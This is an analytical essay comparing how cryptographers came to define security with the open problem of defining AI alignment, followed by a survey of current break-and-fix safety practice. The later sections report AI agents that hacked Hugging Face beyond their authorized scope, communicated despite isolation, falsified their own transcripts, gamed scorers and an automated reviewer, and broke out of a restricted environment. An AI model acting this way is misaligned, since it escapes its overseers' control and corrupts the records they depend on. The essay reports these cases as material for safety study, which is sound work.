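| Garbled circuits | 1986, Yao's talks | 2012, Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway | 2012, the same | Not yet | 26 | 26 |
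| Authenticated encryption | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 2000, Bellare and Namprempre | 2002, Rogaway | 1995, SSL | 24 | 26 |
| Secure messaging | 2004, Borisov and colleagues | 2016, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues | 2019, Alwen and colleagues | 2016, WhatsApp | 12 | 15 |

The median time is 11 years to the first definition and 19 to the one in general use. Some entries are judgement calls. For example, Diffie and Hellman suggested encrypting messages in a way that would reveal tampering, but they didn't name authenticated encryption.

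Public-key encryption and signatures had rigorous definitions more than ten years before they were widely used. Block ciphers were widely used for eight years before their first definition, and authenticated encryption for five. Whether the definition or wide use came first therefore depended at least as much on how soon people needed a primitive as on how hard it was to define.

### How much depends on the starting date

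The lag depends on when we start counting. Public-key encryption took 6 years to get its first definition if we start in 1976, but 33 if we start with Shannon's 1949 article, which already contained the idea behind semantic security. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* mentions a third possible starting point, the earlier classified work in which James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson invented public-key cryptography. Counting from Ellis's secret 1970 report gives 12 years.

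We can recalculate the medians with the earliest and latest starting dates that seem reasonable for each primitive:

| Primitive | Earliest start | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 1949, Shannon | 1978, RSA published |
| Signatures | 1976, as before | 1978, RSA published |
| Block ciphers | 1949, Shannon | 1977, DES adopted |
| Key exchange | 1974, Merkle's proposal | 1978, Needham and Schroeder |
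| Multiparty computation | 1979, mental poker | 1986, Yao's general protocol |
| Garbled circuits | 1982, earliest likely talks | 1990, first paper to use the name |
| Authenticated encryption | 1976, as before | 1995, SSL and SSH |
| Secure messaging | 1991, the email program PGP | 2013, Signal's method |
| **Median years to first definition** | **24.5** | **5.5** |
| **Median definitional lag** | **27.5** | **14** |

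The median time to a first definition varies by a factor of more than four, so 11 years is not a reliable forecast. The lag to the definition in general use varies less, but still ranges from 14 to 27.5 years. Anyone applying these numbers to alignment would also have to choose a starting date, and researchers could reasonably pick dates decades apart.

### Obfuscation, where the definition ended the goal

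Program obfuscation doesn't fit in the table. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. Diffie and Hellman suggested in 1976 that such a "one-way compiler" could turn an ordinary cipher into a public-key one.

The natural definition of secure obfuscation is that having the obfuscated code should be no more useful than running the program on inputs of your choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues formalised this and proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program.

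Their proof uses two programs. The first outputs a secret string b when given another secret string a, and outputs 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Somebody who has the code of both, however well obfuscated, can feed the first to the second and get 1. If the first program had been one that always outputs 0, the answer would have been 0. Somebody who can only run the programs on chosen inputs has almost no chance of guessing a, so they can't tell the two cases apart. The code therefore always reveals something that running the programs doesn't. (The full proof combines both programs into one.)

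The same paper proposed a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve this by finding the alphabetically first program of that size with the same behaviour. But the definition doesn't guarantee that anything in particular stays hidden, and it wasn't obvious how such obfuscation would be useful.

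Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate for an efficient version in 2013, and others soon showed how to build many other primitives from it. Attacks then broke much of the mathematics behind the early candidates. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based a construction on better-studied assumptions, though it was far too slow to use.

Obfuscation went 25 years without a rigorous definition, and when researchers wrote down the obvious one, they had to give up the original goal because it was impossible in general. If alignment researchers define what they want, they might find the same, and have to look for a weaker goal that is still worth achieving.

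### Were Dai's two claims right?

Wei Dai's first claim was that cryptographers took decades to define security against chosen-ciphertext attack and find schemes that achieved it. The definition came 15 years after 1976, or 42 years after Shannon's article. Cramer and Shoup's practical scheme came 22 years after 1976, so "decades" is fair for the whole process. It is also roughly right for the table, where three of the eight lags are longer than 20 years and two more are 19.

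He also wrote that all the earliest deployed public-key algorithms were broken. Diffie's account makes this hard to defend if "algorithm" means the underlying method. The first products included AT&T devices that protected signals between telephone exchanges using Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and Racal-Milgo's Datacryptor II, which offered RSA. Neither method has been broken. The knapsack ciphers were broken, but Diffie doesn't mention any product that used them. He thought that Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme, which is also unbroken in its original form, had probably never been considered for a real application.

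Dai has a better case if he meant the systems as people first built them. The first printing of the MIT report on RSA recommended multiplying two 40-digit primes. The second raised this to 50 digits and the third to 100. Factoring a 39-digit number had been a landmark in 1975, but about a decade later, Diffie reports, a Cray-1 supercomputer could factor numbers twice as long in hours. An early RSA circuit board at Sandia National Laboratories used 256-bit numbers, which have about 77 digits. The Datacryptor didn't use RSA signatures to authenticate the device at the other end, so an attacker on the line could in principle substitute his own key. Engineers could fix these weaknesses with larger numbers and better protocols, without finding a new basis for public-key cryptography.

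### What the table leaves out

The table includes only primitives that got a definition. It omits goals that people stated decades ago and have never managed to define, whose lag is still growing. Such goals are easy to forget because nobody cites a definition of them. Adding two that had gone undefined for 30 years would raise the median lag from 19 years to 22.

A long lag doesn't always mean the definition was hard to find. Rogaway thinks authenticated encryption wasn't defined until 2000 mainly because nobody had noticed there was anything to define. The definition of garbled circuits came late for a similar reason. Defining multiparty computation, by contrast, took sustained work. In 2016 Rogaway argued more generally that what cryptographers work on reflects their community's tastes. The lags are therefore due to both difficulty and neglect, and we can't tell from the dates alone how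 much each contributed.

The community was also very small. Seven of the eight first definitions had at least one author among Goldwasser, Micali, Rackoff, Bellare and Rogaway, and Micali had supervised both Bellare and Rogaway as doctoral students. If a few people had chosen other careers, many of the dates might be different. People outside this group could be slow to learn of its definitions. Soon after the definition of authenticated encryption appeared, the US National Security Agency proposed a scheme that it said had taken a year and a half to develop. Rogaway broke it in minutes while reading the specification. He says he isn't a skilled cryptanalyst, but he knew the definition, which the scheme's designers evidently did not.

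The eight cases aren't independent, because later definitions used ideas from earlier ones. Rogaway traces authenticated encryption through work on block ciphers and shared-key encryption to the definitions of semantic security and signatures. In the definitions of key exchange and garbled circuits, as in Goldwasser and Micali's, an adversary tries to tell two games apart.

The table shows no sign that this borrowing made later definitions faster. The five goals from 1975 and 1976 took a median of 10 years to reach a first definition, and the three later goals took 8, 12 and 26 years, though three cases are too few to rule out an improvement. Alignment researchers would have less to borrow for their first definition, so their position may be closest to that of Goldwasser and Micali in 1982, though even they could start from Shannon's account of secrecy.

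## Whether alignment has an informal goal as clear as secrecy was

When Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security in 1982, everyone already knew that a cipher had to stop outsiders from learning what was in a message. People disagreed about whether particular ciphers did this, and they had overlooked some cases, such as a leaked bit, but the definition made precise a goal they shared.

Alignment researchers may have no informal goal as clear as secrecy to start from. If they disagree about what a definition should make precise, alignment isn't at an earlier stage of the process cryptography went through, and we can learn little about it from the 19 years that cryptographers typically took to reach a lasting definition.

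Goldwasser has doubts of this kind. She was at first interested in using cryptographic tools on alignment, to prevent models from generating bad information, but that raised the question of what counts as bad. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she mentions Wikipedia's description of alignment as "aligning with human values" and says she doesn't know what this means, because human values seem to be "a moving target". Few people have more experience of turning an informal goal into a definition, so her doubt carries some weight. But she was objecting to one very broad description, and researchers have proposed narrower ones.

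### Two questions with three sets of answers

Anyone who talks about alignment has to answer two questions, according to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*. What do they want to align, and what do they want to align it with? Jha and colleagues find three common pairs of answers in the research literature:

- Task Reliability: the measurable behaviour of a system should match what its developers intend. OpenAI used the word this way in 2022, when it described language models that gave untruthful or unhelpful answers as not aligned with their users.
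- Social Judiciousness: a system in use, together with the people and institutions around it, should meet some outside standard, such as fairness.
- Takeover Avoidance: future systems more capable than people should not pursue goals that lead them to seize control.

The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in work on takeover, and other researchers later gave it the wider meanings.

Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals compete. Someone worried about misinformation will want language models to make up fewer facts, but someone worried about takeover may object that a model that understands the world and its own situation better could also be better at deceiving its overseers. Similarly, a recommender system that maximises clicks may do what its developers want and still make its users addicted.

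They also distinguish between getting a system to do what developers want and stopping it from doing what they don't want. In logic, these are the same requirement. Write D(a) if the system performs action a, and W(a) if its developers want it to. Then

for every a, if D(a) then W(a)

is equivalent to

for every a, if not W(a) then not D(a).

Developers can test whether a model solves 500 maths problems, but they can't list every action they would object to. A model can therefore improve on the problems and get worse in ways nobody tested. Jha and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which made up facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5.

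They sort and compare concepts, but they measured nothing themselves. They respond to this objection by saying that researchers must separate the concepts before they can test for conflicts between them. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how large the conflicts are. They suggest measuring whether training models to make up fewer facts also makes them better at scheming.

Jha and colleagues also argue that the disagreement isn't only about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so they conclude that researchers who put other ideals first must find takeover implausible. Those researchers might instead think it likely but too far off, or too hard to work on now. If Jha and colleagues are right, researchers who rank the ideals differently may still share at least one informal goal.

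### Großmann's case that alignment is not well defined

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the stronger claim that alignment isn't well defined at all. He ran no experiments and relies on others' results and hypothetical cases.

Großmann begins by noting that some people call a system "misaligned" when it departs from a target its developers or users had set, while others do so when it causes harm. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people at the time might reasonably have considered this aligned with their intentions. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone who judges by consequences would have to call the system misaligned in retrospect. Großmann points out that almost any failure can count as misalignment if people are free to decide afterwards what they intended. He wants them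 to fix the target in advance, much as courts in negligence cases ask what a person could have known at the time.

Cryptographers left the consequences of a message out of their definitions of security, so a cipher is equally secure whether it hides a medical record or the plans for a bank robbery. Alignment researchers could leave distant consequences out of their definitions too, though many of them care about alignment because of its consequences.

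Fixing the target in advance leads to three further problems. The normative problem is to choose whose values or intentions count when people disagree. Großmann cites several proofs that no method of combining preferences has every property one would like. The simplest difficulty of this kind comes from voting theory. Suppose three people rank three possible answers from a chatbot:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
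|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. No scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This seems harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar binding, and the same help becomes useful for making a weapon.

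The dynamic problem is that values change, which is close to Goldwasser's point, and AI systems may cause some of that change. If people who work with AI agents every day become more willing to let them make decisions, a system could meet the standard partly because it changed the standard.

Großmann considers the reply that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process, so that people needn't agree on values. He finds this more plausible, but says we would then have to define a fair process. He also accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, so his claim applies only to human values and intentions in general.

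### Why secrecy didn't need a list of secrets

People's secrets vary and change as much as their values do, but Goldwasser and Micali didn't need to know which properties of a message a sender cares about or will care about later. Their definition, semantic security, requires a ciphertext to hide every property of the message. They could require this because hiding one property doesn't prevent a cipher from hiding another.

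Values are different because they conflict. If one resident wants a building's AI system to report visitors to the police and another wants it to keep them private, it can't satisfy both. No definition can require a system to serve every set of values at once, so somebody has to choose which ones it serves. This conflict seems to be a bigger difference between alignment and cryptography than the fact that values change.

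A definition of alignment could leave open whose values count, how closely a system must match them and who judges the match. The usual description doesn't specify any of these, as LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He concludes that institutions will have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs.

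Concrete security also lets the user decide how much security is enough. A definition of alignment could similarly take "for whom" as an input. In secure multiparty computation, the parties supply the function f they want to compute, and cryptographers don't have to decide whether it is a good one. But the parties can write f as a circuit, and nobody knows how to specify what a person wants in that much detail.

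LaCroix bases his own definition on the economics of delegation. An alignment problem can arise when a system's objective differs from the true objective of the people it acts for, or when the system and those people have different information. This definition helps explain where failures come from, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular system is aligned, because people and the systems they delegate to nearly always have different information.

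### What 281 papers were trying to align

Disputes among theorists might matter less if most researchers stated clearly what they were trying to achieve. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, checked whether researchers in language processing do so. They started with 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. They kept the 1,089 that matched at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "value" and "moral", then used automatic clustering to remove papers on other topics, which left 790.

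Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of those papers. They judged that 497 were about alignment, and that 281 of these dealt with both text and socially desirable behaviour. They then labelled the goal of each of the 281. The most common label was "underspecified", for abstracts that didn't clearly state a goal.

Dönmez and Falenska also closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture, along with a selection of the others. Some researchers measured values with established psychology questionnaires, while others used "values" to mean whatever people's ratings of answers rewarded. Safety researchers often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether they suited the people who would use the system.

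An abstract that states no target doesn't prove that the paper has none, or that its authors couldn't state one. The sample also comes from a single research community and covers only work on social behaviour, where we might expect the most disagreement.

Cryptographers once did the same when they called signature schemes "secure" without saying against which attacks. So the review is good evidence that this part of alignment research still lacks precise definitions, but researchers can also write this way when their goal is fairly clear.

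### "Secure" also meant several things

The argument for a difference in kind assumes that cryptographers knew what they wanted. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, gives reasons to doubt this. He argues that people construct definitions rather than discover them, meaning that a definition could have been different and depends partly on the habits and interests of the people who wrote it.

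His main example is encryption with a shared key. In 1997 he and three colleagues adapted Goldwasser and Micali's definition to it, and he thought then that this was the only reasonable approach. By 2012 he preferred authenticated encryption with associated data, which must also reveal tampering. The informal goal of encryption had changed as cryptographers worked on defining it.

Something similar happened with block ciphers. Rogaway says that the rejected ideas of security, such as requiring only that an attacker be unable to find the key, could all be made rigorous, but none gave designers a convenient tool. Theorists settled on comparing a cipher with a random permutation, and that definition led even the people who break ciphers to stop treating recovery of the key as the only convincing attack.

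Cryptographic goals can even conflict in the way Jha and colleagues describe. Digital signatures give anyone proof of who wrote a message, and the designers of Off-the-Record Messaging wanted to prevent such proof. A change that helps with one goal can defeat the other. Both goals are part of secure communication, but cryptographers gave them different names and definitions. Jha and colleagues are therefore probably right that no single definition can cover every use of "alignment", but researchers could still define several kinds separately.

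Rogaway's view has limits. Indistinguishability and non-malleability turned out to be equivalent against the strongest chosen-ciphertext attack, which looks more like discovery than invention. He also acknowledges that good definitions usually keep the same core when their details change. Every version of encryption he describes has to hide the message, so cryptographers may have had a clear central goal all along and changed only what they added to it.

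He thinks the best test of a definition is whether it leads to good work. By that standard, alignment researchers could start writing definitions before they agree on a goal, and keep the ones that prove useful. The test wouldn't address Wei Dai's worry that a definition close to the right one could do harm by making people overconfident, because researchers could do years of good work with a definition that omits the failures that matter most.

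### Narrower goals for alignment

Some proposed goals for alignment are much narrower than human values. In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted. He treats the mistake as a problem of knowledge.

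This goal avoids having to decide what is good for humanity. But a system can be aligned in this sense and still do serious damage through incompetence, or help its operator seize power because he wants it to. Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise, since it isn't clear what "trying" means for an AI system or exactly what a person "wants".

A still narrower goal is that a system should not exceed its authorization. Großmann reports that OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems, classify unauthorized behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. His example is OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue, because the task was impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same.

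This goal replaces W(a) (developers want the action) in the formula above with P(a) (somebody has permitted it). People give permission at a particular time and often in writing, so an investigator can compare it with a record of what the system did. This also meets Großmann's demand that people fix the target in advance.

But a system that does nothing never exceeds its authority, and one with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones. In another of Großmann's examples, a model must write a secure chat program but may not attack any software. It notices an unknown flaw in a popular library and avoids the faulty function, but its unusual workaround shows other people where the flaw is. Permissions also never cover every case, so people fall back on what the operator meant, as the agent in the Hugging Face attack did when it wrote about "intended" scope.

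Avoiding takeover is another goal that most people share. Jha and colleagues define misalignment in this sense as optimising for "undesirable effects in the real world", which again raises the question of what is desirable. A simpler version of the goal is that AI systems should not take control from people by force or deception. This version leaves out all lesser harms and cases in which people gradually hand over control themselves.

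These goals, and the other two that Jha and colleagues describe, give different answers in simple cases:

| Goal | Buys apples by mistake | Makes users addicted, as its developers' targets reward | Breaks into a server, wrongly thinking its operator would approve | Works well while waiting for a chance to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Fails | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Social Judiciousness | Meets | Fails | Meets | Meets, until it acts |
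| Avoiding takeover | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Trying to do what the operator wants | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Staying within authorization | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets, until it acts |

Every case in the table meets at least one of the five goals and fails at least one. A researcher who reports that a system is aligned therefore tells us little unless she says which goal she means. Secrecy is limited in the same way, since it doesn't include protection against tampering. Staying within authorization is probably the closest of the five to secrecy, because people can often recognise a violation without first agreeing on what is good.

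### Choosing a goal and expressing it

People who argue about what "alignment" means may disagree about which goal to define, or they may share a goal and disagree about how to formalize it. Cryptographers often disagreed in the second way. For example, they accepted comparison with a trusted party as the standard for multiparty computation, then argued for decades about how to formalize it.

Rogaway describes a simpler case, in which the goal is very clear. A hash function such as SHA-1 turns a string of any length into 160 bits. Its users want it to be infeasible for anyone to find a collision, a pair of different strings with the same output.

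Collisions must exist, because there are twice as many 161-bit strings as possible outputs. This means no hash function can meet a natural definition of security, which is that no efficient program can output a collision. For any collision X and X′, some very short program prints X and X′. It is efficient and always succeeds, even if nobody knows which strings to put in it. We could require instead that no living person be able to write down a collision, but mathematical definitions don't depend on what people know.

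In 1987 Ivan Damgård used families of hash functions, in which the user picks one member by choosing a random key. A program with one collision built in will usually fail for other keys. This became the standard solution, although SHA-1 has no key. In 2006 Rogaway proposed keeping the function as it is and changing the theorems, so that each gives an explicit procedure for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. Anyone who broke the protocol could then produce a collision. In the nineteen years between the two proposals, nobody had needed to change their mind about what hash functions were for.

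Cryptographers also disagreed about which goals to pursue, though less deeply. Some wanted encryption to detect tampering, while others wanted only secrecy. In obfuscation, they gave up the original goal because it was impossible. There were also political disputes. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but give police with legal authority a way to get the key. Its supporters and opponents disagreed about who should be able to keep secrets from whom. Cryptographers could define secrecy without settling that dispute, because the definition works whoever the adversary is.

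The disagreement about the goal of aligning AI with human values is deeper than any comparable one in cryptography, and a better mathematical formulation won't settle it. Much of the remaining difficulty with the narrower goals is in expressing them, and cryptographers solved problems of that kind, though often slowly. But anyone could check a claimed hash collision by hashing both strings, whereas Christiano's goal concerns what an AI system is trying to do, and researchers have no agreed way to check claims about that.

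## How alignment failures are found and patched today

Researchers have no agreed way to check what an AI system is trying to do, so they judge it by what it does in tests and in use. Before Shannon, cryptographers trusted a cipher because attacks on it had failed, repaired each weakness when somebody found it, and couldn't say how much testing would be enough. Much of AI safety now works in a similar way, although AI researchers can measure some things that early cryptographers could not.

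### "Crypto pre-Shannon"

In 2019 Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, compared his field to early cryptography. He specialises in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. For instance, changing the pixels of a dog picture by amounts too small to notice can make an image classifier label it a truck. In his slides for *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, he asked whether the field was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. He thought it was further back: "We are crypto pre-Shannon". He repeated the claim in 2021, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*.

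One of his reasons was a set of figures that he credits to David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia:

| Field | Attack success that a good defence allows | Attack success that counts as a break |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³², about 1 in 4 billion | 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹, or half the time | 2⁰, or every time |

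These are unmeasured rules of thumb, but they show how much the standards differ. A cryptographer calls a cipher broken if an attacker's tiny chance of success doubles, while a machine learning researcher may be pleased with a defence that stops half of all attacks.

Carlini's other reason was about what counts as a small change. Researchers often measure this by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. His slides show an original picture and two altered versions, both at a distance of 75, apparently to illustrate that equal distances can look very different. For example, changing one pixel by 75 brightness levels gives a distance of 75 and may leave a visible dot. Changing 5,625 pixels by one level each gives the same distance but is probably invisible.

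Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, quoted Carlini's phrase and asked whether the field could describe attackers as precisely as cryptographers do. His lecture shows why defining an attacker's success is hard. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer to an input x. If we call a nearby input x′ an adversarial example whenever f(x′) ≠ f(x), then every classifier that ever gives two different answers has adversarial examples. When we gradually change a cat picture into a dog picture, the answer has to switch somewhere, and the pictures just before and after the switch are neighbours.

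We could instead require that f(x′) differ from the correct answer for x′. This is closer to what people mean, but somebody has to supply the correct answer for every possible input, and Evans points out that anyone who could do that wouldn't need a classifier. Villa and colleagues similarly had to assume a test for whether a language model's answer was helpful and harmless.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

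The record of published defences resembles the history of ciphers before 1949. Carlini and his colleagues re-examined 13 defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Four were outside the scope of their tests. Of the other nine, seven broke and two held. Most of the papers had devoted about half their space to evaluation, so the defenders hadn't been careless.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ten bits, so that 0.13 became 1100000000 and 0.97 became ten 1s. The usual attack calculates how each tiny change to the input affects the model's error, then moves the input in the most harmful direction. But a brightness of 0.14 gives the same ten bits as 0.13, so the calculation shows no effect from a tiny change and gives no direction to move in. The harmful inputs still existed, and attackers found many of them by using a smooth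 approximation of the encoding to guide the search.

In 2020 Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues tested 13 more defences, published at three conferences between 2018 and 2020. They broke all 13, reducing the defended models' accuracy under attack to roughly zero. A reviewer complained that the attacks weren't new, which Carlini took as a sign that researchers were testing their defences badly. Many of the defences fell to attacks published before the defences were proposed, whereas the Vigenère cipher had blocked the letter counting that defeated simple substitution.

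Designers also tend to test against attackers who don't know about the defence. Evans helped develop a detector that compares a model's answer for an image with its answers for simplified copies of that image. It caught 98% of the adversarial examples in one test on handwritten digits. Other researchers then attacked such detectors with examples designed to evade them. Cipher designers already had a rule against this mistake in Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

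Two kinds of defence held up better than others. Adversarial training adds successful attacks to the training data, labelled with the right answers. Certified defences prove that no change to a particular input below a certain size will alter the model's answer. Evans reports an attack that, counting any wrong answer as a success, still worked on 64% of images for an adversarially trained model that classifies small colour photographs, and on 7% for one that classifies handwritten digits.

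"Pre-Shannon" is also not quite right because certified defences have a mathematical definition and proofs. But the definition covers only changes to an input that are small by some simple measure, and an attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit.

Defences for language models have recently had a similar record. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

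### Automated repair of ten known failures

Besides failing on adversarial examples, a model can mislead or flatter its users when nobody is attacking it. Developers mostly deal with such behaviour by measuring it and then training the model to do less of it. In 2026, researchers began to automate this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported in March that an AI agent could reduce specific failures, such as political bias, with little human help, and a larger experiment followed in August.

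In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small language model. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each method for about 30 minutes on one processor. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but not the questions.

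A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If the original model got 40% and the trained one got 85%, the method scored (85 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.75. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they couldn't succeed by ignoring a benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

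For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

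The comparison with people was uneven. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten failures. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. Nobody can say whether 72% is enough, or what score would be. In the main experiment, the agents' rule was to stop after 48 hours or when the scores levelled off, but a levelled-off score shows only that the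 agents could find no further improvements.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents re-ran an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and in a few they tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their plans. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported, although their monitor may have missed some cases.

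A version of the work on Anthropic's blog, more broadly titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, states that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper is rightly more careful, because people chose the benchmarks and decided what they should measure. The researchers acknowledge that an agent has no score to improve if a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because the failure is new or was too rare in weaker models for anyone to test. Automation therefore makes the fixing stage of break and fix much faster, but someone still has to find the failures.

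### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI had two such failures in 2026. One involved a model that could work on a problem for days without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using the model saw it do things the company's tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

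OpenAI withdrew the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and on July 20 it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It also acknowledged that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

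That assurance covered only the model's use by employees. Nine days earlier, agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills had begun attacking Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

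The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). All the alterations it saw were small trials, but it couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers, but OpenAI hadn't switched that check on, so the answers they had already worked out would have passed.

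### More monitoring, a delayed model and safety cases

OpenAI again responded with specific repairs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network access and extended its monitoring to more of the models' activity. Staff must now pause an activity that looks like a serious violation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

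These measures mostly limit what a model can reach, or help people notice sooner when it does something wrong. They may work well even if nobody knows why the agents behaved as they did. Kasiski's attack on the Vigenère cipher, by contrast, also showed designers what to fix. The Hugging Face records show what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons, but not which part of their training made them likely to do it. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations that would examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not include that question.

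OpenAI has also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) cites this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The standards can therefore delay a release, but OpenAI sets them itself and revises them as it learns, so an outsider can't tell in advance what results would meet them.

OpenAI has also begun to ask for written safety arguments. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical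 industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced them in some form.

A safety case could improve on break and fix because developers have to write down their claims and evidence before anything fails, so critics can attack a particular step. But it is not much like a reduction in cryptography, which starts from a shared definition and ends with one assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring. The developer of an AI system has to decide what "acceptably safe" means in each case, and much of the evidence is likely to come from the kind of tests that missed the failures of 2026.

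### Who can check that something has failed

Anyone with a pencil could confirm that Kasiski's method worked, by using it to read an intercepted message. METR's team, by contrast, needed OpenAI's permission to see the Hugging Face transcripts, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. (METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.) There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they described the agents as often unreliable.

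Even people with the full record can disagree about what it shows. Using a classifier, METR found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates that used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering were around 50%.

OpenAI's long-running model is a more ordinary example. Its user told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat system, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the results on GitHub. Most people would say that the model broke out of a restricted environment, but they might disagree about the cause. Each explanation suggests a different repair, whether it is that the model defied its user, that it chose wrongly between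 conflicting instructions, or that the barrier was too weak.

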